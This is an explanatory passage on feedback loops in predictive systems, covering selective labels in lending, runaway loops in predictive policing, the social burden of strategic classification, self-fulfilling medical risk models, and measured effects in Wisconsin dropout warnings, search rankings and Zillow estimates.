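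Liu and colleagues suggest choosing the cutoff that most improves the disadvantaged group's average score, subject to a limit on the bank's lost profit, rather than equalising approval rates. In the example, this means lending to 40% of the minority. The group would gain 12 points instead of 10.5, but the extra loans would eliminate the bank's profit from the group. The approach also needs a reliable estimate of how loans change scores, and a credit score isn't a full measure of well-being. A loan for a van may help a courier a lot even if it lowers the courier's expected score.

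### Why a strict cutoff can preserve its own errors

A lender can usually discover that its cutoff is too low, because it sees the defaults. If the cutoff is too high, the lender doesn't see the mistake, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. This is known as the selective labels problem.

Suppose a lender breaks even when 70% of borrowers repay. Among 10,000 applicants with scores from 600 to 649, 75% would repay, but the lender estimates 60% and sets its cutoff at 650. It then collects repayment records only from people who score 650 or higher. Retraining on these records may improve its predictions for those people, but the records contain no evidence that the 60% estimate is wrong.

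Bad luck can have the same effect as a wrong belief. If the lender starts by making ten loans to people in this range, there is a 22% chance that fewer than seven repay. A lender that reacts by raising its cutoff will get no more data from the range, so it won't find out that the result was a fluke.

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez et al., 2019) proves a general version of this. If the first cutoff is stricter than the best one, and no update accepts anyone the previous rule would have rejected, the lender never reaches the best rule. Some common learning methods update this way when they make no errors on their training data, as may happen when a very strict lender's borrowers all repay.

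The proof doesn't cover a model's ability to extrapolate. A logistic regression trained on people with scores above 650 still gives predictions for people below it, which might be good enough to show that the cutoff is too high. Kilbertus and colleagues tested this by simulating a new bank with 10,000 applicants drawn from the distribution of American credit scores. The bank lent to those above a starting cutoff, trained a logistic regression on their repayments, and then lent to anyone with a predicted repayment chance above 70%. With starting cutoffs of 650 or more, the learned rule was practically useless, which they attribute to the model rather than a shortage of data. Lower starting cutoffs could give nearly optimal rules. A low starting cutoff is therefore good protection, but the bank can't tell from its own records whether its cutoff was low enough.

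As a remedy, Kilbertus and colleagues propose giving every applicant some chance of approval. Under their *semi-logistic* policy, the lender accepts everyone above the cutoff and some people below it, with a probability that shrinks as their distance from the cutoff grows. The lender then weights each outcome by one divided by that applicant's probability of approval. If an applicant had a 5% chance of getting a loan, their repayment or default counts 20 times, once for them and 19 times for similar people the lender refused. Without these weights, people just below the cutoff would count for more than people far below it.

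The lending example illustrates the cost. Suppose the lender earns 0.3 units on each repaid loan and loses 0.7 on each default, so it breaks even when 70% of loans are repaid. It approves a random 5% of the 10,000 applicants who score between 600 and 649. These 500 loans are enough to estimate the group's repayment rate to within about two percentage points. If 75% repay, the lender earns 25 units and learns that it could have earned 500 by lending to all 10,000. If only 55% repay, it loses 75 units and learns that its cutoff was right.

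Experimental loans can also hurt borrowers. Under the score changes that Liu and colleagues assume, getting a loan lowers the credit score of someone with a 55% chance of repaying by 26 points on average, while someone with a 75% chance gains 19. A lender that experiments just below its cutoff is less likely to harm borrowers than one that experiments far below it, but it learns less about the people far below.

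Kilbertus and colleagues also tried their method on records from COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They simulated 200 rounds of release decisions, in which the system learned whether people were rearrested only if it had released them. Strict cutoffs did slightly better at first, but policies with some random releases soon overtook them and had made up for their early losses by round 100. These policies also had smaller differences in release rates between white and other defendants. The researchers treated the COMPAS records as ground truth, though they acknowledge that those records probably have selective labels themselves.

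Random decisions are much harder to justify in a criminal court than in a bank. Kilbertus and colleagues reject releasing defendants by a coin flip and call for a wider discussion of the ethics of random decisions in criminal justice. They note that the method doesn't strictly require chance, since accepting every *n*th applicant below the cutoff would also work. That might be easier to administer, but it wouldn't be any fairer to the applicants who are skipped.

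### Sending patrols to the highest-ranked areas

A police force that sends its patrols to the areas with the highest predicted crime is also using a threshold. If it has ten patrols, the cutoff is the score of the tenth-ranked area. PredPol, a forecasting product used by police in Los Angeles and other cities, worked this way. It adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks, so each recorded incident temporarily raised the forecast for the same area. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) repeats one critic's explanation that the model suits earthquakes better than crime because seismographs are everywhere and detect earthquakes wherever they happen, whereas police discover many crimes only where they patrol.

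With a strict cutoff, a small difference in the records can determine where every police patrol goes. Suppose two areas have the same crime rate, but one has ten recorded incidents and the other has nine. A force that always sends its only patrol to the area with the higher count will start with the first area. If it records only the incidents its patrol finds, only that area's count can rise, so the patrol will return there every day.

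Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, show that a gentler rule can run away too. In their model, an officer chooses between two areas by chance, in proportion to past records. They represent this with an urn of coloured balls:

1. The urn starts with one red ball for each recorded incident in area A and one black ball for each in area B.
2. Each day the officer draws a ball at random, goes to the area with that colour, and puts the ball back.
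3. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer never learns this, because the share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting records. With 60 red balls and 40 black ones at the start, the final share of red is 60% on average and usually between 50% and 70%.

If the crime rates differ, the model in the long run sends every patrol to the area with more crime, however small the difference. Suppose the officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, and the urn is half red (A) and half black (B). Then 52.4% of the new balls are black. Once the urn is 52.4% black, 54.8% of the new balls are black. The new balls always contain a larger share of black than the urn does, so the urn's share keeps rising until it reaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues' goal was to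 split patrols in proportion to crime, which would send only 52.4% of them to B.

This result describes what happens eventually, and with such similar crime rates it would take a very long time. If each area starts with 100 incidents, B will have twice as many as A only after about 300,000 incidents. A larger difference in crime rates speeds this up. Forgetting old records should too, because each new incident then makes up a larger part of the evidence. PredPol gives less weight to older incidents, and Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing in each round, although they report similar results without it.

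They ran the urn model with figures for Oakland, California, from an earlier study of PredPol. The area with the most recorded drug incidents had 609, and a randomly chosen area had 7. Estimates of drug use based on health surveys implied a much smaller difference, with 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.36 in the second. Patrols allocated in proportion to these estimates would go to the first area 61% of the time, but in the simulation its share approached 100% within 1,000 days. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) also found that simulated police in Baltimore were less evenly spread after about a year than on the first day.

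Police also learn about crimes from residents, whose calls don't depend on where patrols go. Ensign and colleagues find that these reports weaken the loop without removing it. If reports and patrol discoveries have equal weight, their formula gives the first Oakland area 66% of patrols instead of the correct 61%, which is a moderate error rather than a runaway loop. This assumes that people in every area are equally likely to report a crime, and Ensign and colleagues suspect that the assumption makes their results look better than they should.

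### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues correct the loop by discarding some incidents that patrols discover. After finding a crime, the officer draws a second ball and records the incident only if its colour differs from the first ball's. An incident in a heavily patrolled area is therefore less likely to enter the data.

Suppose both areas have a 10% crime rate, but 90% of patrols go to A. Over 1,000 days, the officer finds 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction keeps 10% of the crimes from A and 90% of those from B. This leaves nine from each, so the new records correctly show that the areas have the same crime rate.

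The drawback is that the force discards 82 of its 100 incidents. Ensign and colleagues mention an alternative that keeps them all by dividing each area's count by its share of patrols. Both areas then get a figure of 100. Kilbertus and colleagues weight loans by the chance of approval for the same reason.

Neither version of the correction works with a strict cutoff, because an area that never gets a patrol has no discovered incidents to keep or reweight. When Ensign and colleagues tested their correction on PredPol's forecasting method, they chose the area to patrol at random, with probabilities proportional to the forecasts. Over 300 simulated years, the patrol shares fluctuated wildly without settling at the right level when uncorrected, but varied around that level with the correction. A police force that always patrols the highest-ranked areas would have to send some patrols elsewhere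 before it could use the correction.

The correction also assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go. If officers search people twice as often in A as in B and so find twice as many crimes, the corrected system sends two thirds of its patrols to A even when the areas have equal crime. The correction removes the effect of how often police visit an area, but not the effect of what they do there. Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction may fail when discoveries or reports don't reflect the true crime rate.

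The model has other limits. It holds crime rates constant, so patrols never deter crime. If they did, discoveries would fall in heavily patrolled areas and the loop would be weaker. The model also uses only two areas. With hundreds, the chance of visiting each one would be small and the estimates would be much noisier. Finally, it assumes that patrols should be proportional to crime. A city might prefer to send patrols where they prevent the most harm, which would require knowing how much harm they prevent in each area.

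### What a higher cutoff costs the people it judges

Raising a cutoff to keep out people who game it also makes acceptance harder for qualified people who fall just short of the new cutoff. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) measure this in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* as *social burden*, the average effort or money that qualified people would have to spend to be accepted.

Suppose everyone with at least 50 points is qualified, and gaining a point costs $100. Group A has ten qualified people, one at each score from 50 to 59. Group B also has ten, but two at each score from 50 to 54. The table shows the average cost per qualified person.

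| Cutoff | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 52 | $30 | $60 | $30 |
| 54 | $100 | $200 | $100 |

Group B would face the same costs if its scores matched group A's but each point cost its members $200. Either way, the gap widens as the cutoff rises, which Milli and colleagues prove under fairly general assumptions about costs. They also prove that the social burden goes up whenever an institution becomes more accurate by raising its cutoff above the level it would choose if it ignored gaming.

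Milli and colleagues illustrate the result with the same sample of credit scores that Liu and colleagues used. Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid, so a higher cutoff widened the gap at every cost per point they tried. The costs are assumptions, so the study shows the direction of the effect but not its size. The measure also counts all effort as a loss, although people who raise their scores by paying off debts may benefit from some of that effort.

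Milli and colleagues recommend that institutions consider cutoffs between one that ignores gaming and one that prevents as much of it as possible. They suggest raising the cutoff gradually if people need time to learn how to game it. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) offers a training method that lets a team control the trade-off between accuracy and social costs.

Gaming could also create a loop that raises the cutoff. In the model of Milli and colleagues, nobody has a reason to go beyond the cutoff, so scores should pile up there. Suppose there are 1,000 people at each score, the cutoff is 600, and people can gain up to five points. Everyone between 595 and 599 moves to 600, which now has 6,000 people. If their extra points don't make them more likely to repay, the lender sees more defaults at 600 than it expected and raises the cutoff. It can stop at 605, because only people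 who really had at least 600 points can reach that.

A team could look for people responding to its cutoff by comparing the number of people just above and just below it, before and after it became known. Milli and colleagues don't test for this in the credit data. An excess of people just above the cutoff wouldn't prove that they were gaming the score, since some may really have improved. The team would also need to check whether those people repay as often as their scores predict.

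A more gradual cutoff may help with gaming as well as selective labels. Suppose a loan is worth $500 to an applicant and each extra point on the score costs $20. With a strict cutoff, anyone less than 25 points short has a reason to pay for the missing points. If the chance of approval instead rises evenly from 0 to 100% over 50 points, each extra point raises it by two percentage points. That is worth $10, less than the point costs, so nobody has a reason to buy any. The lender would also get repayment data from across the whole range, but it would have to refuse some applicants while approving others with lower scores.

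## Why can ordinary accuracy tests miss a feedback effect?

Before releasing a model, a team usually tests it on a *held-out test set* of past records that weren't used for training. (This is not the same as a hold-out group.) The test measures how well the model predicts outcomes under the decisions people were making when those records were created, so it can't show what will happen once people decide differently because of the model.

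*The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with a model that predicted the risk of dying from pneumonia, intended to help hospitals decide which low-risk patients they could treat at home. The model gave patients with asthma a low risk, which matched the records because hospitals had often given them effective intensive care. A held-out test would have confirmed the prediction. But if a hospital had sent asthma patients home because of their low scores, those patients would have lost the care that had lowered their risk.

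Testing the model again after release has a different problem. The new outcomes depend on both how good the predictions are and what people did in response, and an accuracy score doesn't separate the two.

Most accuracy tests measure either discrimination or calibration. *Discrimination* is how well a model ranks people by risk. It is usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random person who has the outcome gets a higher score than a random person who doesn't, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. In a well-calibrated model, about 40% of the people with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome.

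### A useful model that looks wrong

Suppose a model predicts a 40% risk of a heart attack for 1,000 patients and a 10% risk for another 1,000. Both predictions are correct if nobody gets preventive treatment. After the model's release, doctors treat everyone in the first group, which halves their risk.

| Measure | Without treatment | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks among patients with a 40% predicted risk | 400 | 200 |
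| Heart attacks among patients with a 10% predicted risk | 100 | 100 |
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.60 |

The model has helped doctors prevent 200 heart attacks, and its predictions of what would happen without treatment are as accurate as ever. But it now appears to overestimate the first group's risk by a factor of two and seems worse at ranking patients. A hospital that withdrew the model because of these scores could end up with 200 more heart attacks. A more effective treatment would make the model look even worse. If treatment prevented three quarters of the heart attacks in the first group, both groups would have 100 and the AUC would be 0.5.

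Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated this feedback effect with a published model based on hospital records. They took patients whom the model had flagged but doctors hadn't treated, relabelled a share of them as treated, and erased a share of the bad outcomes among those relabelled. As they raised both shares towards 100%, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.24, although the predictions stayed the same. An AUC below 0.5 means that patients with bad outcomes tended to have lower scores than the rest. This happened because many of the patients who still had bad outcomes were ones the model had missed. Real treatments rarely work so well, but less effective ones also bias the AUC downwards.

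In the heart attack example, the *negative predictive value*, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, remains 90% after release. Ansari and colleagues show that using the model doesn't change this measure if the model influences care only through its alerts. That assumption fails if a low score makes doctors less careful, as in the simulation by Vaid and colleagues, where some patients the model had rated as safe died of neglect.

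### A harmful model that looks right

An inaccurate prediction of death can look accurate if it leads doctors to withdraw treatment. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 90% risk of dying, but only 70 would die if all of them received full treatment. Doctors withdraw treatment from 60 of them, chosen without regard to their real chances, and all 60 die. Of the other 40, 28 die. The total is 88 deaths, close to the predicted 90, so the model looks well calibrated. But its prediction was 20 percentage points too high for patients receiving full treatment, and 18 people died who would have lived with it.

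Doctors' forecasts can have this effect without any model. *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest* examined 2,391 people who were in a coma after resuscitation, of whom 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew life support. A panel of 38 experts reviewed these deaths and believed that 913 of the patients could have recovered. Nobody can check the experts' opinions, because the patients didn't get full life support. But a model trained on such records would treat all 1,431 deaths as evidence that similar patients die.

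### When harm and good discrimination go together

A model can harm patients and still rank them well under fairly ordinary conditions, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. They consider one treatment that a patient either gets or doesn't get, one outcome that either happens or doesn't, and a model that predicts the outcome from a single yes-or-no feature, such as whether a tumour grows fast. Doctors treat patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a threshold. The proof rests on four assumptions:

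- Before the model, doctors treated either everyone or no one.
- With the model, they treat one of the two groups and leave the other untreated.
- The proportion of patients in each group stays the same.
- The outcome is never certain or impossible in either group.

Only one group's treatment changes, so any change in the AUC comes from that group. The AUC rises if the predicted outcome becomes more common in the group with the higher score, or less common in the group with the lower score. The researchers use "self-fulfilling" in an unusual sense, to describe a model whose AUC rises or stays the same after deployment. They call a model harmful if one group does worse than it did under the old policy.

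They show that if the treatment makes the predicted outcome more likely in both groups, the AUC can't fall, whatever it was on past data. The model is harmful if doctors stop giving a group a treatment that helped it, or start giving a group one that hurts it. A hospital meets both conditions if it used to give everyone a beneficial treatment and now reserves it for patients with a good predicted outcome. Such policies exist. The Manchester score for small-cell lung cancer, for instance, is meant to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook.

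The paper's main example is a medical centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so the centre wants to give it to fewer people. It builds a model that uses tumour growth rate to predict whether a patient will survive six months, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours because they have the shortest expected survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has stopped treating the patients who benefited most.

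The hypothetical example has no figures, so suppose there are 1,000 patients with each type of tumour. With radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months, and without it 68% do. For fast-growing tumours, the figures are 40% and 20%. When everyone gets radiotherapy, the model's AUC is 0.65. After the centre stops treating fast-growing tumours, 200 more patients die within six months and the AUC rises to 0.75. If the centre had stopped treating slow-growing tumours instead, only 20 more would have died, but the AUC would have fallen slightly.

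Under the four assumptions, the change in AUC shows whether the model was harmful, but only to someone who knows the old policy and whether the predicted outcome is good or bad.

| Who gets treatment under the model | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Beneficial | Harmful |
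| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients likely to have a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The heart attack example belongs in the last row. There, a rising AUC would mean that the new treatment was hurting high-risk patients. This is less likely in practice, because treatments usually need to show an average benefit in trials before approval. The first row requires only that doctors ration a treatment that works.

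To see whether harm required unusual conditions, van Amsterdam and colleagues calculated results for a range of treatment effects. They found harmful models whose AUC rose, some by more than 0.1, even when treatment effects weren't extreme and didn't differ much between the groups. These calculations used no patient data, so they don't show how many real models are like this. The table also doesn't cover a hospital that already treated some patients and not others, which is probably the usual situation. The researchers recommend the table only for judging a model that a hospital has already deployed without a proper evaluation.

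"Harmful" here refers to only one outcome, and a hospital with too few ventilators has to withhold them from someone. The theorem shows that a high AUC is no evidence that the hospital has chosen the right patients, but it doesn't show that rationing is wrong.

### When good calibration is a bad sign

The paper's second main result concerns a model that is calibrated on past data and then used by doctors to choose whom to treat. The model stays calibrated only if, for each type of patient, either the treatment policy hasn't changed or the treatment makes no difference to the outcome. In the heart attack example, it would stay calibrated only if 400 of the 1,000 treated patients still had heart attacks, which would mean the treatment had achieved nothing. van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment isn't useful for treatment decisions.

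This conclusion goes a little too far, because a model can be useful without changing the outcome it predicts. If radiotherapy did nothing for patients with slow-growing tumours, a model that led doctors to stop giving it to them would remain calibrated and spare them the side effects.

With many features, changes in risk can also cancel out. Suppose 1,000 patients of various types all have a predicted risk of 40%, and a new treatment lowers the risk to 30% for half of them and raises it to 50% for the rest. The group still has 400 events, so the model looks calibrated even though it led doctors to use a treatment that harmed 500 patients. The proof avoids this case because it assumes only two types of patient, each with a different score.

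A team that sees calibration drop may retrain its model. Retraining can make predictions match outcomes again without making anyone better off, as it did for the lender whose estimate settled at a 50% default rate.

### Advice for intensive care

Intensive care is especially prone to these problems because doctors there can often change an outcome within hours of a prediction. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives one hypothetical example of each kind.

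The first example involves ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. A hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. After retraining on such cases, the model predicts a 0% chance for such patients. If ECMO later improved enough to save them, the hospital wouldn't find out, because none of them would receive it.

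In the second case, a model warns that a patient with sepsis will have dangerously low blood pressure within six hours. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays stable, and the warning looks like a false alarm.

Balcarcel and colleagues discuss four ways to deal with the problem and say that the right choice depends on the setting:

- **Cluster-randomised trials** assign whole hospitals, units or teams at random to use the model or not. They isolate the model's effect on patients, but they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date.
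- **Prediction under intervention** estimates a patient's risk under a particular treatment. It needs detailed data, preferably from trials.
- **Regular updating** keeps a model in line with current practice, but there is little guidance on how to do it, and careless updates can add new bias.
- **Treatment-naive models** ignore the effect of treatment and leave the team hoping that feedback will be small. The researchers consider this the least desirable option.

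They also want hospitals to measure how often staff follow a model's advice. If staff follow it closely, a drop in accuracy may be a sign of success. This is sensible for the sepsis model. For the ECMO model, though, following the advice closely would make the predictions look more accurate as more patients died, so a hospital also needs to know what staff did in response to the advice.

### What to measure instead

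A prediction such as "40% risk" is incomplete unless it specifies the treatment. It could mean the risk with no treatment, with a certain drug or with whatever doctors usually do. Once a team has chosen one, it can ask how accurate the model would be if every patient were treated that way.

Adding treatment to the model's inputs doesn't answer this question. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a heart-disease model from New Zealand. It predicts a five-year risk of 11% for one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication. Changing the medication entry to "no" lowers the prediction to 8%. The likely explanation is that people on the medication had a history of high blood pressure, which raised their risk and which the model didn't include, so the lower prediction isn't a reason for her to stop taking it. Training the model only on people who didn't take the medication would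 cause the same problem.

Testing a model only on people who happened to follow the chosen policy can be misleading too. Suppose a model predicts that 1,000 patients each have a 40% risk of some event without treatment, which is correct on average. Half are frail and have a 60% risk, and half are sturdier and have a 20% risk. Doctors treat 90% of the frail patients and 50% of the sturdier ones. Of the 50 frail patients left untreated, 30 have the event, as do 50 of the 250 untreated sturdier patients. The event rate among untreated patients is therefore 80 out of 300, or 27%, so the model seems to overestimate the risk.

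The team can correct this with the kind of weighting that Kilbertus and colleagues used for loans. Each untreated frail patient counts ten times and each untreated sturdier patient twice, which gives 400 events among 1,000 patients, or 40%.

Keogh and Van Geloven (2024), in *Prediction Under Interventions*, extend this to treatments that continue over time. They stop counting a patient's follow-up when the treatment departs from the chosen policy, and give more weight to similar patients who stay on it. They applied this method to records of 43,190 people on the American waiting list for liver transplants. The predicted risk of dying or becoming too ill for the list within three years averaged 54.1% without a transplant and 11.7% with one. The model ranked patients' risks fairly well for outcomes without a transplant, scoring 0.749 on a measure similar to the AUC, but little better than chance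 for outcomes with one, scoring 0.561. A single accuracy score might not have shown this difference, which matters when deciding who should get a liver.

Another option is for the model to predict each patient's risk under each treatment, and then to compare the outcome with the prediction for the treatment the patient actually received. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, tested this in simulations of a model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital, where doctors could book follow-up appointments for high-risk patients. The researchers made the model's predictions suddenly less accurate and recorded how soon different monitoring methods raised an alarm. Ordinary monitoring, which ignored the effect of follow-up appointments, was the fastest method in some settings and among the slowest in others.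 Of the methods that allowed for treatment, the most sensitive made this comparison within groups of patients and checked whether the predictions were overconfident. However, its alarms may reflect a problem in one very small group, and they are harder to interpret than a drop in a familiar measure.

Even a perfect score on these measures doesn't show that the model helps anyone. To find out, a team has to compare outcomes with and without the model. The simplest way is to compare outcomes before and after its introduction, but other changes at the same time can distort the result. Liu and colleagues, in their 2025 paper on predictive systems in institutions, also describe comparing people just above and just below a decision threshold. If the threshold is a credit score of 600, applicants with scores of 599 and 601 are nearly identical, so a difference in their later outcomes probably comes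 from the decision. This works only for people near the threshold. Further away, records alone can't easily separate the effect of a score from the effects of the features behind it, because two people with identical features always get the same score. A randomised comparison avoids these problems.

### Can most teams do this?

Many teams have neither a trial nor the data for causal estimates. In the example with frail patients, the weights work only if the hospital recorded frailty and doctors left some frail patients untreated. The second condition becomes harder to meet as the model improves, because doctors who trust it will treat nearly everyone it flags. A team can't verify the first, because doctors may have acted on something they never wrote down. *Making predictions under interventions*, a study of heart-disease prediction in New Zealand, calls validating such models an outstanding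 challenge for this reason. Keogh and Van Geloven cite a review that found 13 studies of prediction under intervention, none of which had assessed how well the predictions performed.

This is a serious practical objection, but it doesn't favour ordinary accuracy tests, which also depend on a causal assumption. A team that relies on a held-out test to justify using a model for treatment decisions assumes that treatment will stay as it was, even though the model is usually meant to change it. Imperfect corrections may also be better than none. In one set of simulations, Keogh and Van Geloven broke their method's assumptions, and in 58 of 64 comparisons it was still less biased than testing only on people who had followed the policy. But they designed those simulations themselves, and an unrecorded influence on doctors' decisions could be stronger in a real hospital.

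A team that can't estimate a treatment's effect precisely can still check how much its conclusion depends on the estimate. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) recommends repeating the evaluation with effects that are, for example, 10% or 20% larger or smaller, and comparing the results with those of a method that makes different assumptions. In the heart attack example, the hospital sees 200 events among 1,000 treated patients. If the treatment prevents 50% of heart attacks, 400 would have occurred without it, and the model's prediction of 40% was right. If it prevents 40%, 333 would have occurred, and the model overestimated the risk. If it prevents 60%, 500 would have occurred, and the model underestimated the risk. Data from more patients would make the observed event rate more precise, but the hospital would still need a better estimate of the treatment's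 effect to tell these cases apart.

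## How large are these effects in systems already in use?

Researchers can measure how a deployed system affects people if they can find a comparison group that got a different prediction, or a different response to the same prediction, for reasons unrelated to their own circumstances. Few systems allow this comparison. The measured effects range from the loss of about two thirds of a search result's clicks to a change in graduation rates that could be zero. Most of the studies measure only outcomes, so they provide evidence of performative effects but not of whether the changed outcomes fed back into the model.

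### Dropout warnings in Wisconsin

Since 2012, Wisconsin's education department has run a Dropout Early Warning System for public school students in grades 5 to 8. It estimates each student's chance of finishing high school on time and labels the student low, moderate or high risk. The department recommends that schools look at high-risk students first, but doesn't require it. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system using the records of about 215,000 students.

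The labels sorted students well, with nearly 97% of low-risk students graduating on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk students and fewer than 70% of high-risk students. To test whether the labels also helped students, the researchers compared those just above and just below a cutoff. The system adds about 0.03 to each score to allow for error, then labels the student high risk if the result is below 0.785. A student with a score of 0.754 is therefore high risk, and one with 0.756 is moderate risk. Because these students have nearly the same scores, a jump in outcomes at the cutoff would probably come from the label, as it would for loan applicants on either side of a credit-score threshold.

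| Change in label | Students compared | Change in on-time graduation (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | 2,746 | +2.2 | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high | 1,888 | +4.8 | −2.0 to +11.6 |

A gain would make the high-risk label a self-defeating prediction, which is what the department wants. But both intervals include zero, and they are wide. With this much noise, the moderate-to-high comparison had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect was about ten points or more. A true gain of 4.8 points would be valuable, since it is roughly the gap between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the study can't distinguish a gain of that size from no effect.

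It also measures only the effect of the label, and only for students near a cutoff. If a counsellor ignored the labels and used the scores to help everyone below 0.80, students on both sides of the cutoff would benefit and the comparison would show no difference. Neglect of the system is a less likely explanation for the result, because the analysis covered only the districts, about two thirds of the total, where someone logged in at least once a year. However, a login doesn't show that anyone acted on what they saw.

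Randomised trials elsewhere have found similarly modest effects. In one trial of 73 schools and about 38,000 students in three Midwestern states, schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence after a year. Perdomo and colleagues report no effect on the other outcomes, including suspensions and low grade averages, but *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) reports a reduction in course failure from the same trial.

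Accurate predictions may change so little because schools lack the money or guidance to act on them, or because individual scores add little to what everyone knows about the schools. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the features, including data on individual students, and another only on facts about the student's school and district, such as its size and budget. Among the 11% of students each model rated most at risk, 61% of the first model's group graduated on time, compared with 68% of the second's. Help that raised a student's chance of graduating by five percentage points would produce about the same number of extra graduates in either group.

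That argument assumes the help works equally well in both groups, which nobody has tested. The simpler model also fails to flag struggling students in good schools. Still, five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts, and identifying those schools doesn't require machine learning. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding help that reliably works.

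The system's predictions can affect its later training data, because the department trains new models every year on the five latest cohorts with known outcomes. But this feedback would be weak. Even if the high-risk label raised the graduation rate by 4.8 percentage points among the roughly 11% of students who receive it, the statewide rate in the training data would rise by only about half a point. The scores do underestimate students' chances of graduating, as they would if the warnings worked, but the gap is far too large for the warnings to explain. For example, White students with a score of around 0.35 graduated about 80% of the time.

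### The order of search results

A search engine's ranking takes effect without anyone deciding to follow it. *An engine not a camera* (Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt, 2024) measured how much the order of results changes what people click. The researchers built a browser extension called Powermeter, which 85 volunteers used for their ordinary searches between September 2023 and January 2024. For each search, the extension hid the page for about 40 milliseconds, picked an arrangement at random and revealed the page. It swapped results or hid advertisements and shopping boxes, but never added anything. After discarding each person's first four days and some unusable records, the researchers had 45,625 clicks, nearly all on Google.

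| Change to the page | Share of its clicks that the demoted result lost |
|---|---|
| First result moved to second place | 44% |
| First result moved to third place | More than 50% |
| Second result moved to third place | 39% |
| First result moved to second place, with advertisements and a shopping box above | 66% |

In the first row, the result's share of all clicks dropped from 43% to 24%. The last row covers only searches where Google normally shows a shopping box, about 3% of the total. It compares pages that had the box and advertisements with pages where the extension had hidden both.

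They used the experiment to estimate performative power, a measure that Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, in *Performative Power*, proposed as an alternative to the usual economic measures of a firm's market power. In its general form, it is

```
PP = max over actions a of
       average over units q of  E| z(q, a0) − z(q, a) |
```

Here a0 is what the firm does now, a is something else it could do, z is the outcome for one unit, and E is the expected value, an average over chance. In the experiment, a unit is one search, and z is 1 if the user clicks the result that Google would have put first and 0 otherwise. Moving that result to third place lowered its click rate by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power over these searches is at least 0.27. The true value could be higher, because Google can do much more than swap two results, and because gains in some searches may offset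 losses in others in the average.

The measure depends on the choice of actions and outcome. In an example from Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, a shopping site gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those arrive when it is among the top two results. They assume demoting the site and adding boxes and advertisements would reduce those clicks by about 53%. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%, of the site's traffic. For a site that gets only 10% of its visitors from Google, the same calculation gives about 4%.

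The top result got the most clicks in every arrangement the researchers tried, so they describe all the arrangements as close to performatively stable. Google's own order wasn't arbitrary, though, since its usual first result got more clicks in first place than other results did when placed there. The experiment measured how strongly position affects clicks. It didn't retrain a ranking system, so it doesn't show how much of that effect Google corrects for before learning from the clicks.

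The volunteers were people the researchers knew or had contacted, so the percentages may not apply to everyone. But the European Commission, in its case against Google over shopping results, reported a loss of similar size for a two-place demotion in Britain. The design also can't detect slow reactions, because each search got its own random arrangement of results. Nobody used a consistently worse search engine for months and learned to scroll down or go elsewhere.

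### Published home-price estimates

Researchers have observed that estimates of home prices affect sale prices, and that sale prices affect later estimates. The American property site Zillow publishes a "Zestimate" of what a home is worth, which buyers and sellers can read before they agree on a price. To measure the Zestimate's effect on the sale price, researchers look for changes in the estimate that have nothing to do with the home, because a good estimate should match the price even if nobody reads it.

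Yu (2020) used records of 120,482 properties sold in the Philadelphia area between May 2017 and May 2019, and found that sale prices respond to changes in Zillow's estimates. Fu, Jin and Liu, in *Does Human-algorithm Feedback Loop Lead to Error Propagation?*, studied updates to Zillow's algorithm that changed its estimates for homes that had not themselves changed. Asking prices and sale outcomes both changed in response. Zillow then quickly revised its estimates for those homes and for similar homes nearby, so its earlier estimates influenced its later ones.

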